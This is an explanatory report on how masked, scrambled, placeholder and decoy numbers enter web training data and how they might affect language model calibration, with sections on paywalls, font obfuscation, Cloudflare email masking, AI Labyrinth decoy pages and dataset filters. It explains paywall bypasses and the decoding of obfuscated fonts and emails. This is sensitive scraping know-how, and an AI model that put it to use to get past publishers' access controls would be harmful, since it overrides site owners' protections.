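# Masked, scrambled and placeholder numbers in web training data, and what they do to language model calibration

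## How web pages become training text, and what calibration means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from text that software collects from the web. That text contains many figures, such as prices, populations and growth rates, and some of them are defective. A publisher may have blanked them out to sell the full version, scrambled them to stop automated copying, or invented them to fill a sample table. Such figures could affect a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. No known study isolates that effect, so the evidence has to come from theory and from measurements of similar cases.

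The sales page for APO Research's *Global Signal Peptide Market Size, Manufacturers, Opportunities and Forecast to 2030*, a report on signal peptides used in cosmetics and medicines, has blanks and placeholders where figures should be. According to its summary, the world market "was estimated at US$ million in 2023" and will grow until 2030 at a "CAGR of xx%" (CAGR is the compound annual growth rate). The lines for North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific have similar gaps, and the top three vendors "accounted for approximately % of the revenue". A later edition, APO Research's *Global Signal Peptide Industry Growth and Trends Forecast to 2031*, moves the dates forward and keeps the blanks, so the gaps come from a template.

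A model can learn some facts from this page, such as the names of manufacturers and the types of peptide they sell. It can also learn that sellers of market reports hold back the numbers in their free summaries. The page doesn't give the size of the market, so a model, like a careful reader, should come away without a figure.

The same sales site also has the sentence with its blanks filled in. Bosson Research's *Global Baijiu Market Research Report 2023(Status and Outlook)* (2023) puts the market for baijiu, a Chinese grain spirit, at USD 95210 million in 2022 and forecasts USD 117894.41 million by 2029, with a CAGR of 3.10%. Compounding the 2022 figure at 3.10% for seven years gives the 2029 figure to the second decimal place, so the forecast adds no information to the other two numbers, and its precision comes only from arithmetic. A model that trains on both pages gets nearly the same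 sentence twice, once with numbers and once without.

### From web page to model

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard process, in which developers collect raw text, clean it into a single set of plain documents, and then train a model on it in phases.

The process starts with a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves copies of the pages. Many model builders start from the archive of Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used some filtered version of it. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of crawling. The archive keeps a page's HTML code but, as Baack notes, no styling files and in most cases no images or other media.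 It therefore usually lacks the font that turns the stored codes of scrambled numbers back into readable digits.

Extraction turns the HTML into plain text and strips out menus, hidden elements and styling. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common extraction programs on the same pages and then applied the same filters to the output. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so under more than one program. jusText generally removed tables, resiliparse sometimes merged their columns, and trafilatura could lose the contents of cells. A table that is complete on the screen may therefore be missing values in the training text, even though nobody masked them. On a test of questions about tables, a model trained on resiliparse's version of table-rich pages scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for a model trained on trafilatura's version and 1.6 for one trained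 on jusText's.

Filtering then removes most of what the crawler found. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues document the whole process in *Olmo 3* (2025), for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with 252.6 billion documents and kept 38.7 billion after applying rules about web addresses, length, symbols, repetition and language. They also cut lines with too many numeric characters. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents. None of these rules tests whether a figure is true.

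A tokenizer then cuts the remaining text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. It turns "xx%" into tokens like any other string. An outright blank leaves no token, so in the signal peptide sentence "US$" is followed directly by "million". *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model of the same name trained on a total of 20.7 trillion tokens, including web text from Common Crawl up to October 2025.

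In pretraining, the first training stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of this text, and each time the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The Olmo 3 models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this way. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text it receives. The task does not distinguish tokens that state measured facts from tokens left over from a template.

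Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this meant training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. During post-training, a model can learn to respond that it lacks a figure, or to guess if guessing earns more reward.

### What calibration means

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and has 70% confidence in each answer. If about 70 of the answers are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence *q*:

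P(the answer is right | confidence = *q*) = *q*

Expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. To compute it, a tester groups the model's answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

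A language model's confidence can be the probability it assigns to a token or a percentage it writes in its answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by repeated sampling. They asked a model the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If 70% of the samples fell into the largest group, the confidence was 70%. Base models were well calibrated on question-answering tests when they answered directly, although nobody had trained them to be. This calibration did not hold after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, or when models reasoned step by step before answering.

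Nakkiran and colleagues also point out that the definition "depends crucially on the distribution", meaning the collection of cases being counted. This is central for defective figures because they involve two different collections.

A language model's calibration can be measured against its training text or against facts about the world. A model is calibrated to the text if the probabilities it gives to continuations match how often those continuations occur there. It is calibrated to the world if, for example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true.

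A model can be well calibrated to its training text and badly calibrated to the world. Suppose 1,000 web pages state the growth rate of a certain market. On 600 of them the rate is 5.2%, a made-up number copied from a demonstration table, and the other 400 give the true rate, 3.1%. A model that matches the text will give 5.2% a probability of 60%, even though that rate is wrong. If the model has learned about many markets in the same way, the claims it makes with 60% confidence will be true far less than 60% of the time. Masks have a similar effect. If 30% of sentences of a certain form continue with "xx", a model calibrated to the text gives "xx" a 30% probability, even though "xx" is never the actual growth rate.

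Theoretical work on false statements by language models often uses calibration in the text sense. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write *p* for the distribution of the training text and *p̂* for the base model. They take the set *A* of all strings to which the model gives more than a certain threshold probability, and measure miscalibration as

δ = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|

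δ compares how much probability the model puts on the strings it rates as likely with how often such strings appear in the training text. It does not depend on whether the strings are true. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, and that a base model with a small δ will still make errors where the facts follow no pattern, as with people's birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that models which predict text well can be expected to produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

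The two senses of calibration can therefore diverge even when every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues assume true training text in their 2025 proofs. They discuss false text separately, under the old programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and say only that error rates may be even higher, without formal analysis. So their theorems set a lower bound on errors for clean text but don't establish how much masked or invented figures add.

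Base models often look calibrated to the world, even though pretraining ties them only to the text. On popular trivia the two nearly coincide, since most pages that name the capital of France name the right city. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose also assumes that the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. For market sizes of obscure chemicals, the text may not match the facts, and the questions may resemble too little of it, so good calibration on trivia is weak evidence of good calibration on these figures.

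Post-training can also affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and expected calibration error by 13.1%. An overconfident figure from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that masked text on any particular web page caused the overconfidence, because post-training alone could have produced it.

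### Four kinds of defective figure

The signal peptide page has a visible gap or mask, where a blank, letters or asterisks replace a number. Anyone reading the sentence can tell that something is missing.

Other pages scramble their numbers with a custom font. The Chinese film site Maoyan displayed ratings and box-office takings normally in a browser, but the blogger 叫我阿柒啊 (2021), in *爬虫入门到放弃07*, found only meaningless codes in the page's source, which the font turned into digits on the screen. Without the font, a crawler gets empty boxes or odd characters instead of the takings.

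Scrambled text can also look like a valid number. *Prevention of Web Scraping and Copy and Paste of Content* (Wei, 2024), a patent application, describes fonts in which each character shape has a new stored value. If a digit's new value is another digit, the screen may show 574 while the stored text reads 218. Something similar happened on the results pages of Russia's Central Election Commission in September 2021. The vote counts looked right in a browser, but copying them produced gibberish or, worse, wrong numbers.

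The last kind is the realistic fake, a value that somebody invented to fill a template or demonstration, or to replace real personal data. The same false value appears on the screen and in the stored text.

Masks and noise are recognizable by their form. A simple search for "xx%", or for a currency sign directly followed by "million", will find many masks, and filters that count symbols can catch noise if a page has enough of it. These checks miss scrambled numbers made of ordinary digits. To detect those, someone has to compare the stored text with the page as a browser displays it, which requires the font. Arithmetic sometimes helps, because when one digit replaces another throughout a table, the columns usually stop adding up to their totals. Realistic fake numbers can pass even this test, since a careful designer makes the sample totals add up. Detecting them requires knowledge from outside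 the page or a label such as "sample data", if extraction has kept the label.

### Three possible effects

The simplest possibility is that the model copies the mask. When asked for a market summary, it might write "a CAGR of xx%" or leave a blank before "million". This would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't mislead the user, who could see that the figure is missing.

A model might instead learn false values, such as the 5.2% from the demonstration table or the 218 from the scrambled page, and later repeat them as fact. Scrambled digits and realistic fakes can cause this, but a blank has no value to learn. The risk presumably grows with repetition, so a sample table that thousands of sites have copied should matter more than a single odd page.

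The most general possibility is that the model learns that a number always appears where a sentence calls for one, as after "valued at US$". If a number nearly always follows those words in the training text, the model may supply a plausible one even when it has no basis for it. If so, invented figures should strengthen this habit, while masked ones such as "xx%" should weaken it by showing the model sentences where the number is missing. A filter that removes masked pages but lets realistic fakes through could then, in theory, make the habit stronger.

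A false value that a model has learned and a number that it has made up can look identical in its output. One way to tell them apart is to ask for the market size of an invented product. No web page can have given that figure, so a confident number in the reply suggests that the model tends to fill in a number wherever one is expected.

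## How web pages come to carry masked, scrambled and dummy numbers

The number a reader sees on a web page can differ from the characters in the page's HTML, and both can differ from what reaches a training set. Publishers create some of these differences to sell their content or to stop bots from copying it. Others come from faults in crawling and extraction, or from placeholder text that nobody removed. Some techniques leave an obvious gap in the text, but the more troublesome ones leave a wrong number that looks right.

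### Paywalls

A paywall can work on the publisher's server or in the reader's browser. If the server cuts the article short, visitors without a subscription receive only the headline and the first few paragraphs, and a crawler stores only that text. The stored copy lacks the figures further down, but it has no false numbers in their place.

When a paywall runs in the browser, the server sends the whole article with a script, a small program that hides the text until it confirms a subscription. A crawler that doesn't run scripts therefore stores the full article, including its numbers. Google's *Fix Search-related JavaScript problems*, a help page for website owners, warns that some paywalls work this way and that it isn't a reliable way to limit access. Google added the warning in August 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search On JavaScript-Based Paywalls* (2025).

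*Keeping out the Masses* (2019) describes a manual check of paywalls on 115 sites. Of these, 48.2% covered the article with a pop-up, 44.5% cut the text short and 7.3% sent the visitor to a login or subscription page. The researchers also tried to bypass the paywalls of 32 news sites, and got past all 28 "soft" paywalls, which let visitors read some articles free, but none of the four "hard" ones, which don't. The soft paywalls checked access in the browser and the hard ones checked it on the server, so a site that appears to cut its articles short may still send the full text to a crawler.

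Many soft paywalls allow each visitor a few free articles, typically four. Deleting cookies, the small files in which a browser stores this count, got past 75% of the paywalls in the test. A crawler that keeps no cookies looks like a new visitor on every page, so it may get every article free. However, these measurements are from 2019, and some publishers have since moved their paywalls to the server.

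The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* is one of them, but its earlier paywall was more unusual. It sent the whole article to everyone in a simple cipher and showed non-subscribers a blurred version. *unobfuscate spiegel plus*, code that trent2 published to undo the cipher, moves each character back one place in the computer's character table. The site must therefore have moved each one forward, so that "2016" became "3127" and "12 Millionen Euro" became "23 Njmmjpofo Fvsp". A 9 becomes a colon and the German decimal comma becomes a hyphen, which turns "3,1" into "4-2".

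A crawler that visited at the time would have stored the cipher text. The 3127 looks like an ordinary number, but the words around it are gibberish, so a filter that checks whether a page is in German should reject the page. In a later comment on the code, a user reports that *Der Spiegel* had stopped sending about 95% of the article to non-subscribers in any form. After that change, a crawler would have found a short, correct text instead of a long, scrambled one.

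### The dispute over Common Crawl

People now dispute whether Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, contains paywalled articles. On November 4, 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner. According to a summary in PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising, Reisner found millions of articles in the archive from newspapers and magazines that normally charge readers, including *The Economist*, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Browser-based paywalls use code that runs in the reader's browser to check for a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it keeps the complete article.

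Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that the crawler goes "behind paywalls", logs in to websites or uses any method designed to evade restrictions. Skrenta wrote that it identifies itself as CCBot and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

The two accounts of the crawler are compatible. If a publisher's server sends the full text to anyone who requests the page, a crawler can collect it without logging in or evading anything. Skrenta's reply doesn't cover paywalls that are scripts the crawler ignores, and Google's warning confirms that such paywalls exist.

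They disagree more sharply about deletion. Common Crawl had told publishers it had removed 50%, then 70%, then 80% of their articles, but Reisner found no content file with a modification date after 2016. Common Crawl's online search tool also showed "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains whose pages were in the archive. Skrenta answered that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without breaking them. Common Crawl instead leaves the addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to the old copies through its public tools. In effect, he admits that the old text is still in the files, where anyone who has downloaded them can use it.

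Publishers have continued to object in 2026. In April, Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 of them, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*, had opted out of the archive. In June, the trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

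Browser-based paywalls are the best case for the accuracy of figures in training text, because the archived article contains the numbers that subscribers see. If publishers succeed in withdrawing their articles, a larger share of the remaining text about companies and markets will presumably come from free teasers, which often leave out the numbers.

### Withheld figures on sales pages

Sellers of market reports usually remove the number from a teaser before putting the page online, so it is missing from the HTML that both readers and crawlers receive. As on the signal peptide page, the seller may replace the number with a mask such as "xx" or leave a blank, which produces phrases like "from $ million to $ million".

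An "xx" is good evidence that somebody withheld a number or never entered one. A blank is more ambiguous. The software that fills in the page's template may find the market size field empty and print nothing. Or the seller may show the number as an image or load it with a script, so that a reader sees a complete sentence but the crawler gets "$ million". The training text is identical in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the original page gave a figure.

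Statistics portals withhold numbers on a larger scale. Statista, a German company, offers more than a million statistics and reserves about 93% of them for customers with paid accounts. Its free pages describe what a statistic measures, often with asterisks in place of the value. A crawler without an account can thus collect a long, fluent description that lacks the value but may still include the source, year and unit. Those details would be enough for a model to write a convincing sentence around an invented value.

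### Fonts that change the digits

A website can use a custom font to show prices or ratings to people but hide them from bots. A computer stores text as codes, one for each character. A font file contains a drawing for each character, called a glyph, and a table called the character map that links codes to glyphs. A normal font links the code for "9" to a drawing of a 9, but a font that scrambles text might link the code for "1" to that drawing. The browser follows the character map, so the reader sees the right number, but the page's text still contains the code for "1".

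A free program by solarhell, in *font_obfuscator*, makes such fonts. In its published example, the stored digits 6982075431 appear on the screen as 0123456789:

| Digit on the screen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in the HTML | 6 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a shop wants to display a price of 998. According to the table, it must store each 9 as a 1 and the 8 as a 3, so the HTML contains 113. A crawler records the price as 113, with no sign that anything is wrong. If only the digits use the special font, the product name and the rest of the sentence remain readable, so the scrambling is much harder to catch than the *Spiegel* cipher, which garbled the words too.

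The errors are also large and irregular. Prices of 889 and 998 appear in the HTML as 331 and 113, which reverses their order. Averaging over many pages wouldn't recover the true price level.

Large tables contain some clues that the digits have been scrambled. With this font, a 4 becomes a 0, so a price of 450 turns into 076, and few real prices begin with a zero. In many collections of real figures, such as populations or company revenues, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. A 1 becomes a 9 in this font, so about 30% of the scrambled numbers would begin with 9. A single price on a product page gives a filter too little evidence, unless the real price begins with a 4.

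The same program has a second mode, which replaces digits with codes chosen at random from Unicode's Private Use Area. Unicode, the international standard that assigns codes to characters, leaves the 6,400 codes in this area undefined for private use. The font displays the chosen codes as digits, so the reader still sees 998, but the crawler doesn't have the font and collects three codes with no standard meaning.

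The well-documented cases on Chinese listing sites are of this second type. 21CTO's *Cracking Dazhong Dianping's CSS Encryption* describes how the restaurant guide Dianping hid its numbers behind private codes. To read them, the tutorial's program downloads the font, draws each glyph as a picture and runs text recognition on it. Another Chinese tutorial, *python反反爬虫系列一(文本混淆)*, reports the same protection on dish names and customer reviews.

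The film site Maoyan, whose hidden box-office takings 叫我阿柒啊 described, also served different fonts at different times, so the same codes could stand for different numbers on different copies of a page. A model can sometimes work out a fixed cipher from enough examples, but it can't work out one that keeps changing unless it also gets the fonts.

The evidence for font scrambling in training data is uneven. The tutorials show that large sites have used private codes, which lead to visible gaps or noise. Software for producing well-formed wrong digits is freely available, and public bodies have used something similar on Russian election pages. But the tutorials don't show popular shops or listing sites replacing one ordinary digit with another, which is the kind of scrambling that would teach a model false prices.

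### Email addresses, images and hidden text

The most uniform mask on the web probably replaces email addresses, not numbers. Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects other sites' web pages, hides the email addresses on those pages so that spammers' bots can't collect them. Cloudflare's *Email Address Obfuscation* explains that the company replaces each address with a link with the text "[email protected]" and adds a script that restores the address in the reader's browser. Cloudflare turns the feature on automatically when a customer signs up.

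The real address is still in the HTML, but in code. *An Analysis of Cloudflare's Email Address Obfuscation* works through an example that begins 6e040b. Each pair of characters is a number in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use, and the first pair, 6e, is the key. The script combines the key with each later number through an operation called exclusive or (XOR). It compares the two numbers in binary, digit by digit, and writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match:

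01101110 (6e, the key) XOR 00000100 (04) = 01101010 (6a)

The result is 106 in decimal, which is the code for the letter "j". Combining the key with the next number, 0b, gives "e", and so on to the end of the address.

Anyone can reverse this masking, because the key is included with the encoded address. Ordinary text extraction keeps the link's text but discards its target, which contains the encoded address, so the training set gets only "[email protected]". The analysis itself ends with a few lines of code that decode the address, but in a plain-text copy of the post, the output of that code is also "[email protected]", because Cloudflare masked it too.

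The string is the same on every site, so it is easy for a filter to find and for a model to recognise. In this respect it is more like "xx%" than like a scrambled price.

People also hide addresses by hand. Amsalem and Berger (2026), in *Deobfuscating Academic Email Addresses*, collected the home pages of 100 security researchers who had hidden their addresses with pictures, emojis, downloadable contact cards and spellings such as "name at domain dot com". Amsalem and Berger then gave the HTML to ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for the addresses. Of 1,500 replies, 1,222 were correct and 260 were wrong. Some errors came from guessing a common pattern, such as first name, dot, last name. Developers who train on such pages can therefore either leave the masks in place or have a model decode them and risk adding plausible false addresses.

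Turning a document into an image can hide all of its numbers. *AIRRI* (2026) presents a tool that turns teaching material into images that are readable to people but difficult for AI systems. The tool draws the text in a common web font, distorts the letters and their layout, and saves the result as an image. A text crawler that stores no images gets nothing from such a page, not even a sign that it contained numbers.

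The opposite approach adds text that is in the page's HTML but hidden from readers. *ExpShield* (2024) proposes protecting web pages by inserting random words that the page's styling makes invisible, or characters with no width. The paper points out that common tools such as Beautiful Soup, a program for reading HTML, keep text even if the page tells the browser not to display it. A more careful extraction program may remove it. An invisible character in the middle of a price could split the number in two for a tokenizer without changing what the reader sees. *ExpShield* predicts that its insertions will also make filters more likely to discard the whole page, and describes this as a further benefit for the page's owner.

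### Figures lost by accident

Many figures disappear without anyone trying to hide them. The largest measured loss affects PDF files, the usual format for annual reports and official statistics. Until March 2025, Common Crawl stored only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file, and since then it has stored the first five mebibytes.

Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the effect of truncation on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, using complete copies that other researchers had downloaded later. The one-mebibyte limit cut off 23% of the documents, but these were the long ones, and they contained 63% of all the text. Documents of more than 50 pages made up 5% of the collection and held over half of its text. Foppiano estimates that with the current limit, 30% of the text would still be in files that Common Crawl cuts off.

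Cutting off the end of a PDF can make even its beginning unreadable, because a PDF isn't stored in reading order and programs often need information from the end of the file to find the pages. Foppiano cut the long files at one mebibyte and tried to read them with two common programs. PDFium failed to open 96.7% of them. PyMuPDF opened nearly all, but got no text from 72.4%. Overall, PDFium recovered 1.4% of the text and PyMuPDF recovered 11.4%.

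So the whole report usually goes missing. This changes the mix of text a model is trained on, though it adds nothing false. A national statistics office's 300-page report with the true figure may drop out, while a short sales page with "xx" in place of the figure stays in. Some dataset builders download the truncated files again from their original addresses. This recovered 53.5% of the truncated files in FinePDFs, a large public collection of text from PDFs, according to Foppiano.

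Web pages rarely hit the limit. The share of HTML files that Common Crawl cuts off fell from 2.2% to 0.04% after the change, according to its own figures, which Foppiano cites. Web pages lose numbers later, during extraction, when programs drop tables or empty their cells, as the comparison by Li and colleagues showed. A paragraph that refers to "the figures below" may then have no figures below it.

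Cleaning Wikipedia's text for training can remove measurements. Editors write many measurements as templates, which are short instructions that the site's software turns into text. For a road, an editor might type {{convert|12|km|mi}}, and readers see "12 kilometres (7.5 mi)". Wikipedia's downloadable files contain the templates rather than the text readers see. Some programs for cleaning these files delete all templates, so "The road is 12 kilometres (7.5 mi) long" becomes "The road is long". The new sentence is grammatical but has a different meaning, and it contains nothing that would let a filter or a model detect the missing number.

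Animated counters produce false numbers by accident. Many company websites have a row of statistics that count up to their final values, such as 1,200 customers and 35 countries, when the reader scrolls to them. The HTML often contains only the starting value, and a script does the counting, so a crawler that doesn't run scripts stores "0 customers" and "0 countries". Unlike a blank or an "xx", a zero could be a real customer count.

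### Filler, sample tables and decoys

Some text on the web is only a placeholder. Designers have long used "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" and the garbled Latin that follows it to show what a page will look like before the real text is ready. The words come from *De finibus bonorum et malorum*, a work on ethics that Cicero wrote in 45 BC. Richard McClintock, an American Latin scholar, traced them to a passage in which Cicero argues that nobody loves pain for its own sake. "Lorem" is the second half of *dolorem*, the Latin for pain. Letraset sold the text on sheets of transfer lettering in the 1960s, and the layout program PageMaker helped spread it to computers in the 1980s.

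Lorem ipsum is easy to recognise as placeholder text and contains no numbers. Designers laying out a price list or a sales dashboard need numbers, and no placeholder digits are equally recognisable, so they make up realistic ones. DataTables, a popular add-on for displaying tables on websites, has a demonstration table of employees whose first entry is Tiger Nixon, a system architect in Edinburgh with a salary of $320,800. Developers who build on the example sometimes leave its rows in place, so the invented salary appears both on the page and in the HTML that crawlers collect.

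The context of the demonstration page makes it obvious that the data are fake. But if the row is copied to another site, or if text extraction removes the headings and menus, there may be nothing left to mark it as an example.

Decoy pages are a newer kind of filler, made for crawlers. In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which any of its customers can switch on. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that AI crawlers were sending more than 50 billion requests a day to its network, and that blocking them tends to alert their operators, who then change tactics. AI Labyrinth instead lets a suspicious crawler in and gives it hidden links to AI-written pages, which lead to more such pages. This wastes the crawler's time and also identifies it as a bot, because no person can see the links it follows.

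Human readers never see these pages. Cloudflare says it shows the links only to suspected scrapers and tells search engines not to index the pages, but the text could still end up in the training data of whoever runs the crawler. Cloudflare says it wants to avoid spreading misinformation, so the content is "real and related to scientific facts" but unrelated to the site being crawled.

That statement describes Cloudflare's aims more than its results. The post explains how the system picks a range of topics, has an open-source model write about them in advance, and removes anything that could run as malicious code, but it mentions no fact-checking. If the model invents a date or a percentage, the decoy page will contain it. AI Labyrinth targets crawlers that ignore no-crawl instructions, so training sets that start from Common Crawl should have limited exposure if its crawler obeys robots.txt,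 as Skrenta says.

Amsalem and Berger suggest in their 2026 paper that a website could detect visitors that behave like bots and give them "slightly altered or decoy contact information", while still showing people the real address. They acknowledge that this raises ethical questions, and they didn't build it. The same method would work for prices or statistics. Decoys would be worse than a scrambled font for anyone who trains on the data, because a font can be compared with the stored text, but a crawler given a decoy receives only the false number.

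## What data filters remove and what gets through

Developers discard most of the pages in a crawl before they train a model. Their filters target spam, broken text and poor writing, and almost none of the rules concern numbers. Rules written for other purposes still remove some masked figures, but invented figures in clean sentences and tables are more likely to get through.

### How common defective figures are

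Nobody seems to have published a count of masked figures in training data, before or after filtering, though the tools to make one exist. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built software that can count strings in more than 35 terabytes of text and used it on ten training collections. They published counts of duplicates, toxic language and personal details such as email addresses, but not of "xx%" or "US$ million".

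Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested a rule for filler text that discards every page containing "lorem ipsum". It removed less than 0.5% of the tokens in their sample. The filler itself made up even less, because that figure includes the ordinary text on the discarded pages. However, the sample had already been through a first round of filters, which may have caught the worst pages.

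Filler is a bigger problem in Latin, because language detectors tend to classify lorem ipsum as Latin. A filter that keeps it out of an English collection can therefore put it into a Latin one. CC-100 is a collection of web text in about 100 languages. Ströbel's *Latin part of cc100 corpus* describes removing all the "pseudo-Latin" from its Latin part before training a Latin language model. About 390 million tokens remained after this and some other cleaning, but Ströbel doesn't say how much of the original was filler.

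The most ambitious attempt to label damaged text is by Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*. They started with 248.4 billion documents from Common Crawl, removed duplicates, non-English text and low-quality pages, and labelled the remaining 23.6 billion. One set of labels covers missing content:

- cut-off text
- "click here" references that lead nowhere
- text that makes no sense because its context is gone
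- missing images or figures
- missing tables or data that the text refers to

Another set of labels covers extraction faults, such as leftover HTML, encoding errors and badly parsed tables. Other labels give the document type. "Truncated" includes paywalled pages, and "Machine-Generated" includes lorem ipsum and garbled text.

None of these labels is for masked numbers. The sentences on the signal peptide page are complete except for their numbers, so a labeller could reasonably decide that the page has no missing content.

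Hojel and colleagues had a large language model, Qwen2.5-32B, label 104.6 million documents, and trained a much smaller model on the results to label the rest. To save time, the small model sees only the beginning, a random middle part and the end of any document longer than 30,000 characters. They checked its labels against those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents, using a version of Cohen's kappa:

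κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is how often two labellers agree, and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For extraction faults, the small model agreed with the larger ones on 79% of documents, but chance would have produced 71%, so kappa was only 0.27. Kappa was 0.48 for missing content and 0.88 for a document's broad subject. Six people also labelled documents to check the models, but they didn't label missing content or extraction faults.

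The paper doesn't report how many documents received each label. Anyone could count the public labels, but with agreement this weak, the counts would partly reflect the small model's mistakes. The agreement expected by chance is high, which suggests that a large majority of documents share one label for extraction faults, presumably "no artifacts".

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer set of labels, covering three billion documents from several training collections. The "severely degraded" category includes scrambled text, missing characters and encoding errors. Text in the old *Spiegel* cipher would belong there, but a price whose digits a font has swapped would not, because it reads normally.

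Idahl and colleagues also examined 10,000 documents from each of the five quality levels of Nemotron-CC, a large English collection made by Nvidia. Even the top level contained incomplete documents and pages of pure marketing. In German, HPLT 3.0, which is less heavily filtered than FineWeb-2, had more fragments and degraded pages. These results are consistent with filters removing some damaged text but not all of it. The researchers tested their labels against those of Gemini 3 Pro rather than people's, so the evidence again depends on a model's judgement.

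### The early rules

Google researchers built C4, one of the first large filtered collections of web text, from a single month of Common Crawl in 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) lists its filtering rules. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules DeepMind developed to filter training data for its language model Gopher. FineWeb, which Penedo and colleagues built at Hugging Face, reuses rules from both and adds three based on features of a page's lines.

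| Collection | What its main rules remove |
|---|---|
| C4 | Pages with "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket or a word from a public list of obscene terms; pages with fewer than three sentences; lines without closing punctuation, with fewer than five words or with the word "JavaScript" |
| Gopher | Pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words; an average word length outside 3 to 10 characters; more than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words; more than 90% of lines starting with a bullet point or 30% ending in an ellipsis; fewer than 80% of words containing a letter; fewer than two of eight common English words; too much repetition |
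| FineWeb | Pages that fail Gopher's rules or most of C4's; pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of characters are in repeated lines, or at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters |

C4's lorem ipsum rule is the only one aimed directly at placeholder text, and it is crude. It deletes a long, useful page over one forgotten paragraph of filler, and it also deletes articles about lorem ipsum. It misses "[insert figure]", "your text here" and any filler that starts later in the Latin passage.

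The curly bracket rule was meant to remove computer code. It also removes pages with template fields that software failed to fill in, such as {price} or {{company_name}}. The drawback is that it discards every other page with a curly bracket, including most programming tutorials.

C4's punctuation rule removes the most real figures, because table rows rarely end with a full stop. It deletes those rows and keeps the sentences around them. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule alone removed about 30% of tokens, and left it out of FineWeb. In their tests, their own rules on punctuation, repeated lines and short lines removed about 10%, 12% and 4% of tokens respectively. Price lists and statistical tables consist largely of short lines without punctuation, so a page with little else on it is likely to fail these rules too.

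Later developers began to publish measurements of each document and let users choose the filtering thresholds. The second version of *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives each document a lorem ipsum score, which is the number of times the phrase appears divided by the number of characters. Users can then drop pages that are mostly filler and keep an article that mentions the phrase once.

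The documentation for Essential AI's *Essential-Web* lists the same score, along with measures of curly brackets and of lines that end in an ellipsis, but the collection's filter uses none of the three. The filter rejects most pages with an English score below 0.6, which should catch a page that is entirely lorem ipsum, but an English page with one paragraph of filler can stay.

### One sentence through the filters

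A shortened version of the signal peptide sentence shows how these rules treat a masked figure:

"The global signal peptide market was estimated at US$ million in 2023 and will grow at a CAGR of xx% until 2030."

The sentence passes C4's rules for lines because it has 22 words and ends in a full stop. It also contains no curly bracket, "JavaScript" or "lorem ipsum". But C4's list of obscene terms includes "xx", presumably because pornographic sites use it. C4's program looks for a listed word with a space or symbol on either side, which matches the "xx" in "xx%". C4 would therefore delete the entire page for obscenity, not for the missing number. If the seller had left a blank instead of "xx", the page would stay.

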